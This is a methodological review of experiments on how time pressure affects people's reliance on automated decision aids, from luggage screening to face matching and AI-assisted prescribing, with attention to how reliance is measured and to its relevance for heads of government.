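# Time pressure and reliance on automated decision aids: what the experiments show and how far they apply to heads of government

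## What these experiments study and the terms they use

An automated decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Airport screeners, pilots, doctors and military planners use such aids, often under time pressure. Since the 2000s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments that shorten people's deadlines and observe how they respond to the aid's recommendations. One worry behind this work is that hurried people will simply do what the aid recommends. A more hopeful view is that they will use the little time they have to check the recommendations that most need it.

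This report considers heads of government because a crisis can leave them only minutes to act on an assessment that software helped to prepare. Researchers cannot realistically experiment on serving leaders during a crisis, so the evidence comes from screeners, pilots, officers and many students.

### A typical trial

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 48 novices act as airport luggage screeners. Each trial with the aid began with a coloured circle, red if the aid had classified the next bag as containing a gun or a knife and green if it had classified it as clear. Two seconds later, an X-ray image of the bag appeared for a fifth of a second and then went grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small window across the grey area, which showed them the bag piece by piece, while a clock in the corner counted down from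 5 seconds in one group and from 10 in the other. A red or green frame and the words "threat item" or "no threat" stayed on the screen throughout. Participants pressed one key for a threat and another for a clear bag, and a trial without an answer counted as "clear".

The mouse window, which let the researchers record how much of each bag people had looked at, is unique to this experiment. The rest of the design is standard, with a case to judge, a recommendation, a deadline, and a person who is free to disagree. Rieger and colleagues warned participants that the aid might miss a weapon or report one that was not there, and let them decide whether to follow it. Each participant also screened half of their bags without the aid.

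### Scoring the person and the machine

Aid reliability is the share of cases in which the aid's recommendation is correct. In the luggage experiment it was 85%. Each block of 60 bags held 30 with a weapon and 30 without, and the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. A red signal was therefore right 29 times out of 37, and a green one 22 times out of 23, so two signals from an aid with a single reliability figure can deserve quite different amounts of trust. The aid was deliberately set to give more false alarms than misses, because builders of safety equipment usually prefer a needless search to a missed gun.

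Judging whether an aid helps requires two baselines. The manual baseline is how accurately people do the same task without the aid, which here was 88.3%. The aid-alone baseline is the accuracy they would get by following every recommendation, which equals the aid's reliability, 85%. With the aid, people were 86.3% accurate, slightly better than the aid alone but slightly worse than they had been without it, so the aid did not improve their accuracy.

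The deadline affected accuracy more than the aid did. Averaged over aided and unaided bags, accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. At the shorter deadline, people scored slightly lower than they could have by pressing the key that matched the colour. This gap can be wider with a better aid, and it can occur without time pressure. In other luggage experiments, reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

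### Reliance and compliance

Compliance means acting as the aid recommends when it gives an alarm or a recommendation. Reliance means letting the aid's output settle one's own decision, whether or not the aid is right. The two often coincide, but not always. For example, a participant who sees a red frame, finds a knife in the bag and presses "threat" has complied with the aid, but may not have relied on it at all, because the knife would have settled the matter without the red frame. An experimenter who counts only agreements between person and machine will therefore mistake much independent judgment for reliance, and researchers in this field put much of their ingenuity into telling the two apart.

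Over-reliance is accepting an aid's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance gets most of the public attention, but users have more chances to under-rely on an aid that is usually right. With an 85% reliable aid, a block of 60 bags contains nine chances to accept wrong advice and 51 to reject correct advice.

"Reliance" has a narrower meaning in some of the original literature. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. In the alarm research that took up this suggestion, "compliance" means responding when the alarm sounds, and "reliance" means refraining from action or precaution while it stays silent. A pilot who never looks at the engine gauges because no warning light has come on is relying on the system in this sense. The distinction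 is useful because false alarms and missed events can weaken the two habits to different degrees. In this report, "reliance" has the broader meaning unless the text says otherwise.

### Automation bias

Automation bias refers to errors that people make because they use an aid's output in place of their own search for information. *Automation*, a final report by Skitka on research for NASA, divides these errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

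Skitka's first experiment shows how researchers provoke both. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. One group had an aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could err but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

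The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments, and participants followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one participant followed none of these instructions.

Over all 100 events in the same experiment, the group with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the group without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Participants underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. People can evidently underrate an aid and still follow it when it is wrong. The count of commission errors is harder to interpret than the count of omissions, because people without an aid receive no false prompts and so provide no baseline. Skitka did not vary the deadline,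 although the joystick task kept everyone busy.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) lists three ways a commission error can happen. The person may not have made all the checks that would have exposed the aid's mistake, may have made them but discounted the result, or may have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. The paper also reviews earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not fully verified it.

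The field's critics usually fear uncritical acceptance, which means adopting a recommendation without looking at the evidence that could show it is wrong. Only failing to check fits that definition. Someone who reads a gauge that contradicts the aid and follows the aid anyway has exercised judgment, perhaps badly. A short deadline probably acts mainly by reducing checks, since checks take time. It is less clear why a deadline would make people discount evidence they have already seen.

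### Deadlines and felt pressure

Ordonez and Benson (1997), in *Decisions under Time Pressure*, distinguished time constraints from time pressure. Any task with a deadline has a time constraint, but it creates time pressure only if the deadline causes enough stress that the person feels a need to cope with it. For example, a screener with an hour to check one suitcase has a time constraint but is not under time pressure.

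The same time limit can cause pressure on one question and be ample for another, so experimenters have to estimate how often a limit will cause pressure. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) is a plan for a study in which doctors, nurses and final-year medical students would use a search engine to answer clinical questions under realistic time pressure. In an earlier study with similar questions, clinicians had needed 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The researchers therefore chose limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes, and estimated that the 3-minute limit would cause pressure on 84% of the questions and the 6-minute limit on half of them.

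The time pressure people feel depends on both the time they have and the time they need. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, asked people to rate the pressure they would feel under various combinations of the two. A model based on the relative difference between the two times fitted the ratings better than one based on the plain difference or the ratio. Under this model, being five minutes short should feel much worse in a ten-minute task than in a two-hour one.

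From here on, "time pressure" means a deadline short enough that the person feels it and must change how they work. The 5-second limit in the luggage experiment meets at least the second condition, because people with that limit uncovered 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% in the group that had 10 seconds.

### How people cope with too little time

Psychologists had studied decisions under time pressure for decades before experiments included automated aids. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list the three responses that this older literature cites most often. In acceleration, people process the same information faster. In filtering, they pay more attention to some of the information than to the rest, and drop what they consider least important first. In omission, they ignore some of the information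 entirely. (This is different from the omission errors above, which concern events that the aid failed to report.) Filtering and omission are similar, and some writers treat them as one.

Acceleration and omission can occur together. When a bag held no weapon, the luggage screeners with the shorter deadline searched faster but still covered less of the image before declaring the bag clear.

Most later work on filtering goes back to a 1974 article by Peter Wright, who found that people under time pressure concentrated on the negative information about their options and neglected the positive. Others repeated the result, but a 1990 study found the opposite preference. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, reconcile the findings by arguing that people keep whatever information is important to the task, whether negative or positive. This explanation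 is plausible, but it was made after the fact and predicts little unless one can establish beforehand what a person will consider important.

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) adds another response to time pressure, which is to switch from a laborious rule that weighs everything to a simpler one that may lose little accuracy when time is short. The extreme case is to choose at random. Maule and Summers mention that people may also fall back on habit. In one experiment they discuss, a small group of participants accounted for all the missed deadlines and may have ignored them. They also report that people who filter more tend to accelerate less, so a deadline may affect people differently.

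Most of this evidence comes from students making hypothetical choices between apartments or gambles. Maule and Summers had found no test of whether it held for experienced managers, so they asked 220 professionals, most of them managers or directors, to describe a recent decision made in a hurry. They identified six strategies in the answers, but these were recollections, and people may not remember accurately what they skipped.

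### Three rival predictions

A decision aid gives a hurried person one more piece of information to deal with. This piece is unusual because it is supposed to sum up all the rest. How a deadline affects reliance on the aid depends on how people treat the aid's output.

If people under time pressure regard the aid's advice as the most important thing on the screen, they will filter out everything else and accept the advice uncritically. Boussemart and colleagues started from the related hypothesis that people under time stress rely more on automated tools to cope with the extra work. In a simulated drone task, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that participants searching for targets under time pressure depended more on the aid than those with time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not, so greater dependence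 on an aid does not prove that decisions are worse.

People might instead use selective checking, in which the aid helps them decide which recommendations to verify in the limited time, and they accept the rest. With the luggage aid, it would be sensible to accept most green signals, which were almost always right, and use the time to check the red ones. This is harder than accepting every recommendation, because a person needs some idea of where the aid tends to fail or which mistakes would be serious.

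The last possibility is that people ignore the aid because consulting it takes time. Boussemart and colleagues found something similar among participants planning missile strikes. Several said afterwards that they should have called on the automated planner when their orders suddenly changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had never considered it worth the effort to learn. Clinicians also give lack of time as a main reason for not looking up answers, according to van der Vegt and colleagues, although a search engine only supplies evidence and does not recommend a decision. The time and effort needed to consult the aid are probably what matter here, since a planning tool has to be opened, understood and checked, whereas a coloured frame can be read at a glance.

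These predictions differ on what happens when the advice is wrong. If people accept advice uncritically, a shorter deadline makes them follow both wrong and correct recommendations more often. If they check selectively, they still catch many of the errors, provided they check the right cases. If they ignore the aid, its recommendations neither help nor harm them, and their score moves towards the manual baseline for that deadline.

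Rieger and colleagues had thought the aid might reduce the effect of the short deadline, as it would if hurried people relied on it more, but they found no sign of greater reliance. People with the aid stopped searching weapon-free bags earlier, but the shorter deadline did not measurably strengthen that tendency. The researchers point out that the experiments with the opposite result had used much tighter deadlines, and that their own participants had little reason to defer to an aid that was right 85% of the time when they could do better without it.

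## Measuring acceptance and checking separately

Researchers can tell uncritical acceptance from selective checking only if they know what a person did with a recommendation and whether the person looked at the evidence first. Many experiments record only participants' answers and infer the rest. This is risky because several popular measures change under a deadline even when people treat the advice the same way.

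An invented example shows how. An aid gives yes-or-no advice and is right 90% of the time. A person answers first, then sees the advice and may change their answer. If the aid agrees, they keep their answer. If it disagrees, they switch to the aid's answer in a random half of cases. Their first answer is right 80% of the time without a deadline and 65% of the time with one. Their errors are independent of the aid's, and the deadline doesn't change their chance of switching when the aid disagrees.

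When there are only two possible answers, the person and the aid disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. This happens on 26% of trials without the deadline (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) and 38% with it (0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65). The other figures follow from these.

| | Without the deadline | With the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy alone | 80% | 65% |
| Trials on which person and aid disagree | 26% | 38% |
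| Final agreement with the aid | 87% | 81% |
| Switch rate (share of all trials) | 13% | 19% |
| Switch rate given disagreement | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrong advice that matches the final answer | 60% | 67.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 77.5% |

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of trials on which the final answer matches the aid's. In the example, it falls from 87% to 81% under the deadline because the person's initial answers matched the aid's less often, not because the person became more independent. Agreement can also be high without any reliance on the aid. A person who is 80% accurate and never sees this aid's advice would still match it on 74% of trials.

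The switch rate is the share of trials in which a person drops an initial answer for the aid's. It doesn't count cases in which the two agreed from the start, so it comes closer to measuring influence. But in the example, the switch rate rises from 13% to 19% under the deadline while agreement falls, even though the person's willingness to defer stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the switch rate would wrongly conclude that the deadline had made the person more dependent on the aid.

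Dividing the number of switches by the number of disagreements solves this problem. The switch rate given disagreement is 50% both with and without the deadline. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's recommendation given that it differs from their own. They leave reliance undefined when the two coincide, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes these cases.

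The "switch fraction" has different denominators in different papers, so readers have to check which one each paper uses. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They describe the switch fraction as a percentage of all decisions, whereas *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides by the number of decisions in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Under time pressure, the two calculations can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

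To measure a switch rate, researchers must record each person's answer before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this at least in part. When the advice comes first, researchers have to compare people who had the aid with people who did not instead.

Even the switch rate given disagreement is hard to interpret, because a deadline changes which cases end in disagreement. People guess more when they are hurried, and someone who has guessed has good reason to follow an aid that is right 90% of the time. The rate could therefore rise because people recognise that their first answers have become worse.

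Guo and colleagues deal with this by separating two ways of losing accuracy: deferring too often or too rarely, and deferring on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Suppose that participants are right 85% of the time, but would be right 94% of the time if they always made the best possible choice between their own answer and the aid's. Suppose also that they would be right 92% of the time if they deferred just as often as they do now, but on the most suitable cases. They then lose two percentage points by deferring too often or too rarely and seven by deferring on the wrong cases. The method is demanding because researchers need to know how likely the person and the aid are to be right on each kind of case, but it can show that people who seem too trusting mainly have trouble telling good advice from bad.

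### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance seems the most direct evidence of a problem, and 13 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis measured it. However, the results also depend on what researchers count as over-reliance.

The broadest version counts every trial on which the aid was wrong and the final answer matched the aid's. In the example, this share rises from 60% to 67.5% under the deadline. The increase comes entirely from people who had made the same mistake before they saw the aid's advice, so the aid did not mislead them.

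A stricter version counts only the trials on which the person began with the right answer and gave it up. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call such a case a negative consultation and use it to measure automation bias among pathologists. This removes the shared mistakes, but the result still depends on the denominator. In the example, negative consultations fall from 40% to 32.5% of all cases of wrong advice, because a hurried person has fewer right answers to give up. They stay at 50% of the cases in which someone with the right answer received wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all aided assessments, including those in which the aid was right, so their rate also depends on how often the aid errs.

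The corresponding measure for good advice is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the aid is right. Reporting both measures helps distinguish two effects a deadline can have. If people take more good advice as well as more bad advice, they have become more deferential in general. If only their acceptance of bad advice rises, they have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

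All these measures are based on too little data. A good aid is rarely wrong, so an experiment with a realistic aid gives participants few chances to accept its errors.

### Estimates on a scale

Where the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A person who first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway would usually be sensible if the adviser is well-intentioned and has judged independently.

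The formula divides by zero if the initial estimate equals the advice. If the two are close, a small change produces a large score. For example, someone who goes from 58 to 65 after hearing 60 scores 3.5. People who move away from the advice get negative scores. Many researchers clip all scores to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can distort the average.

They therefore use a normalised form, which cannot leave that range:

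normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

This measure doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. The person who says 40 and hears 60 scores 0.25 whether they move up to 45 or down to 30. Anyone whose first estimate equals the advice and who then changes it scores exactly 0.5, however large the change. These cases may be rare, but a deadline could make them more common by making people's estimates more erratic, and some of the apparent increase in reliance would then be noise.

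An average weight of advice also doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone compromises, or from one in which half adopt the advice outright and half ignore it. Only the second group contains people who might be accepting advice uncritically. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both weight of advice and switching as measures of how much people rely on an aid, and treats measuring whether they should have relied on it as a separate, harder problem.

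### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory is a standard framework for yes-or-no judgments about uncertain evidence. It separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from two rates. For a screener checking bags for weapons, the hit rate is the share of bags with a weapon that the screener calls threats, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bags without one that the screener calls threats. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve.

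sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a screener without an aid has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Sensitivity (d′) is then about 1.7, and c is 0, which means the screener favours neither answer. After a red signal from an aid, the rates rise to 90% and 35%. Sensitivity is still about 1.7, but c has dropped to about −0.45, so the screener is more willing to say "threat" but no better at telling threats from non-threats.

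This is useful for studying deadlines, since a deadline should mainly reduce sensitivity, while advice should mainly move the criterion. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* reports the second effect in a perception experiment whose cues were right two thirds of the time. The paper gives the ideal shift in criterion as the logarithm of the odds implied by the cue, divided by d′. With odds of two to one, the ideal shift is about 0.35 for a person with a d′ of 2 and 0.69 for a person with a d′ of 1. If a deadline halves people's sensitivity, their ideal shift doubles, so a larger shift does not in itself mean that they have stopped thinking.

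A shift in the criterion also doesn't show how people combine the advice with their own view. In one popular model, they look at the evidence every time and require less of it to say yes when the aid has said yes. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, argue that any tendency to agree with the aid would shift the criterion in the same direction. They asked people whether images made of random dots were mainly blue or mainly orange, gave them a 93% reliable aid, and compared their sensitivity with the predictions of seven models. The predictions of the two least efficient models came closest.

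One of the seven is the rule in the invented example, which Bartlett and McCarley call the coin-flip model. People who follow it reach an accuracy midway between their own unaided accuracy and the aid's. The rule is crude, but real behaviour may not be much better. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with help from an aid, and performance again fell closest to the least efficient models tested.

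### Recording what people check

None of these measures shows whether anyone looked at the evidence. To find out, researchers have to build a task that records looking, as Rieger and colleagues did with the mouse window in their luggage experiment.

The simulated life-support system used by Manzey and colleagues hides its readings instead. Participants have to click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph to see its values, which stay visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four particular readings are enough to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis. The researchers can therefore tell, for each recommendation, whether the participant opened everything needed to verify it. For a similar purpose, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked during simulated drone flights in which an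 aid monitored the health of the aircraft's systems. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses.

These records show what people ignored more reliably than what they considered. A person who never opened a reading cannot have used it, but one who did open it may still have discounted it or failed to take it in. Incomplete checking is also not always careless, since a screener who finds a knife in the first corner of a bag has no reason to search the rest.

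People short of time check less whether or not they have an aid, so experiments need to compare how much checking drops with the aid and without it. Averages can also hide selective checking. Someone who opens half of the relevant readings for every recommendation and someone who opens all of them for half of the recommendations have the same total, but only the second is checking selectively. Researchers therefore need to record both checking and acceptance on each trial, then test whether people direct their checks at the advice most likely to be wrong.

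### Time pressure in a face-matching task

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports the best test of the invented example. The 129 participants, recruited online, each saw 78 pairs of faces and had to say whether the two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10. The faces then disappeared, and participants gave a first answer with no time limit, choosing between "definitely", "probably" and "guess". Next they saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

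The system was right on 92.3% of the 78 pairs, and the researchers told participants this in the instructions. It made six errors, two at each viewing time. A real recognition network had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers created the errors by reversing its answers on six of the pairs that were hardest for it to classify.

Shorter viewing made people less accurate, and the aid then helped them more. The first-answer figures here are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

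| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Switch rate (share of all trials) | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

Both the gain and the switch rate were significantly higher at 2 seconds than at 10. Hua and colleagues conclude that greater time pressure increased reliance on the aid. The aid's verdict did determine more of the final decisions, but that does not necessarily mean people had become more willing to defer to it. The researchers note that participants had "more opportunity" to change their answers under pressure because their first answers were worse, as in the invented example.

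Someone who started with these first answers and settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have reached final accuracy of 77.6%, 78.9% and 80.0%, within half a percentage point of the participants at each viewing time. The larger gain at 2 seconds is therefore not evidence of greater deference.

The switch rates allow for a slightly larger change in people's willingness to switch. If people and aid erred independently, they disagreed on about 39% of trials at 2 seconds, 37% at 5 and 35% at 10. People would then have switched on about 45%, 46% and 42% of those disagreements. If that share had stayed at 42%, the overall switch rate at 2 seconds would still have reached about 16.5%. More than half of the rise from 14.8% at 10 seconds to 17.7% at 2 seconds can therefore be explained without any change in willingness. The rest is about a third of one trial per person. Independence is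 only an approximation, because the aid's errors fell on pairs that were probably hard for people too. Hua and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the exact rate.

Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people under time pressure would endorse more of the aid's errors. The aid's wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at every viewing time, but the drop did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = 0.29). This is only weak evidence that pressure is harmless, because each participant saw just two of the aid's errors at each speed, a limit they acknowledge.

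The test was also biased against their prediction, because it compared drops in percentage points and hurried people have fewer right answers to lose. In the invented example, accuracy on the aid's errors falls by 40 points without the deadline and by 32.5 with it, although willingness is the same. The proportional drop is a fairer comparison, since it is close to the share of right first answers that people gave up. Hua and colleagues report it as 44.4% at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 and 31.1% at 10. These figures suggest that people resisted bad advice better when they had longer to look, but the paper gives no significance test for them, and they rest on very few trials.

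An earlier experiment by the same researchers adds to the doubt, because it means that only one of two attempts produced a significant result. It had the same aim, a large sample and an easier set of faces, and its results pointed in the predicted direction but were not significant. The researchers suspected that people had done too well unaided for the aid to help much, so they chose harder faces for the second attempt. They planned and registered both experiments in advance and disclosed the failure. Their explanation is reasonable, and it also fits the view that extra switching comes mainly from extra mistakes.

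The clearest sign that people used the advice somewhat selectively is that they switched to it less often when they were more confident. When the aid was right, participants switched to its answer on 30% of trials where they had guessed, 16% where they had answered "probably" and 6.7% where they had answered "definitely". Guesses were wrong more often, which explains some but not all of this difference. If first answers were as accurate on these trials as they were overall, participants switched in roughly 70% of disagreements after a guess, 44% after "probably" and 25% after "definitely".

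Deferring to the aid when unsure is sensible, but it is different from checking its answer. When the aid was wrong, people switched after 33% of their guesses, about as often as when it was right. They could hardly have checked the aid's verdict, because the faces were gone by the time it appeared.

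## Choosing the deadline and the moment the advice appears

Researchers who test how time pressure affects reliance on a decision aid must choose how to limit participants' time and when to show the advice. In an advice-first design, people see the recommendation before making their own judgment. In an advice-second design, they answer alone and may then revise. Depending on these choices, time pressure can seem to increase reliance, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The design of the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, for example, prevented participants from checking the aid's verdict, even if they wanted to.

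### Ways to make time short

Hua and colleagues limited how long the material stayed visible but set no time limit on answers. This lets researchers control exactly how much evidence people can take in, and nobody can overrun the viewing time. But people can still think about the advice for as long as they like. Someone who has seen two faces for 2 seconds has poor evidence but may not feel hurried, and blurring the photographs might have much the same effect.

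A response deadline puts pressure on the whole decision. People can check the advice until time runs out, but they have to look, weigh and answer within that time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) gave military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, and moved on to the next case if they had not answered.

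The researcher must also decide how to score a missing answer. In the luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues counted it as "clear", so a screener who ran out of time was marked wrong if the bag held a weapon and right if it did not. The shorter deadline lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 on bags without, and the scoring rule may explain part of that difference. The rule can also distort measures of reliance, because a timeout looks like agreement with the aid after a green signal and disagreement after a red one, although the person may not have decided anything. One participant in the 5-second group never pressed the key for a clear bag and waited for the time to run out instead.

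Some timers only remind people to hurry. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, put a 60-second countdown next to each puzzle. It turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers. Participants could keep working past zero, so they could overrun on a hard puzzle and make up the time on an easy one. But people can also ignore such a clock, which gives the researcher less control over how much pressure they are under.

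Experimenters can also change the task partway through, as Boussemart and colleagues did when they altered the time requirements late in a missile-planning mission. This is closer to a real emergency, but participants also have to revise a plan they have already made, so the effect of having less time is hard to separate from the effect of the new orders.

People have more reason to check selectively when they can spend the time they save on one case on another. With a fixed limit on each case, accepting a recommendation at once leaves no extra time for the next one, so people have little reason to ration their checks between cases, though they can still choose which parts of a case to examine. A limit on the whole job gives them that reason, and real deadlines are often of this kind. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time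 Pressure in Computational Pathology*, used a 10-second countdown for each image, but point out that pathologists in practice face a volume of specimens to get through. In *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programming with AI tools, participants had either 1 hour or 4 hours to build a web application and could divide that time as they liked.

### Setting the limit and confirming that people feel it

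A time limit is hard to interpret without knowing how long people take when they have no limit. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people without a limit matched faces in 5 to 6 seconds, so 10 seconds of viewing was ample and 2 seconds was too short. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first ran a shorter version of their experiment to find out how much time the task needed, then chose limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds, from barely enough to plenty.

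An average can mislead if some cases take much longer than others. In the 10-second group of the luggage experiment, correct answers took about 3.1 seconds on bags with a weapon and 6.5 seconds on bags without one, because people can stop searching once they find a weapon. A 5-second limit therefore left enough time for a typical bag with a weapon but not for a typical bag without one.

If the time limit is too short for anyone to examine the material, people can only guess or follow the aid, and following a good aid makes sense. Greater reliance under such a limit doesn't show whether people would skip checks they had time to make. As Rieger and colleagues suspect, this may explain why earlier experiments with much tighter deadlines found greater reliance. An experiment with only two time limits can't show where checking becomes impossible, but three or four limits can at least show whether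 reliance changes gradually.

Researchers can ask people whether they felt hurried. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), a program switched time-pressure signals on and off while people answered maths questions. Most participants said afterwards that the signals created pressure and a sense of urgency, and one said they stopped him concentrating. Rastogi and colleagues asked their 47 participants how often they had used all the available time. Fifteen said frequently, 24 occasionally, six rarely and two never. This suggests that the limits often put little pressure on them, although the question covered the longer and shorter limits together.

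Behavior is better evidence of time pressure than self-reports, especially the behavior of people working without an aid. If a deadline makes these people faster and less accurate, it has clearly changed how they work. If it does neither, we can learn little about time pressure from a finding that reliance stayed the same.

### How alternating conditions hid an effect

Swaroop and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. Participants often had to chain the rules together, for example by working out that some symptoms implied low blood pressure, which along with other symptoms called for tranquilizers. The best medicine addressed the most symptoms. Another correct medicine addressed fewer and earned half a point.

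The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its recommendation, which made the advice fairly easy to verify. One group had no aid, one saw the advice first and one saw it second. For a fourth group, the program picked one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. Over-reliance was the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people ended up agreeing with.

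In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in every other shift. About half started with timers. In the advice-first group, over-reliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). It rose by similar amounts in the advice-second group (from 0.37 to 0.42) and the mixed group (from 0.59 to 0.65). Time pressure therefore seems to have had little effect on over-reliance.

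Comparing people with themselves usually makes an experiment more sensitive, because some people accept advice much more readily than others. But it works only if they return to their old habits once the timers are removed, and these participants did not. Those who began without timers learned a faster way of working in their timed shift and kept it up in their later untimed shift, so their two untimed shifts differed. Those who began with timers also carried their behaviour over into the untimed shifts.

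A rough calculation shows that carry-over from timed to untimed shifts could make a large effect look negligible. People who started without timers worked one of their two untimed shifts before any time pressure, while those who started with timers worked both afterwards. Only about a quarter of all the untimed shifts therefore show how people behave before anyone has hurried them. Suppose that time pressure raises over-reliance by 18 percentage points, as it did for advice-first in the second experiment, and that the change persists fully. Averaging over all the shifts would then reduce the difference to 4.5 points, and the first experiment found 5. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation does not work for the mixed group.

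Another result supports the same conclusion. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more and a less over-reliant half. A person's group in the first shift predicted their group over the remaining three only if the first shift had timers. The analysis of people whose first shift had no timers covered only 41 participants, so it could easily have missed a real link. Practice could also explain the change in behaviour, because people knew the task least in their first shift and would probably have become faster anyway.

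Carry-over is a risk in any experiment that gives the same people both long and short deadlines. The risk is probably smaller when the program shows the next case only once the time is up, because someone who has learned to hurry can't move on early.

### Separate groups for timed and untimed work

In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each of 316 people to work with or without timers for a single 20-minute block. The puzzles and the kinds of advice stayed the same.

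| | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Score without timers | Score with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Advice-first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice-second | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.44 | 76 | 54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

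The timers clearly worked, even though nobody enforced them. When timed, people without an aid took half as long and scored much lower. Over-reliance in the advice-first group rose by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) and was then significantly higher than in either of the other aided groups.

With a deadline, over-reliance rose by only 8 points when the advice came second, 10 points less than when it came first. This is weak evidence that answering before seeing the advice protects people from the effect of a deadline. Going by the published standard errors, the 10-point difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that timers increase over-reliance when the advice comes first, but it does not establish whether they do so when it comes second.

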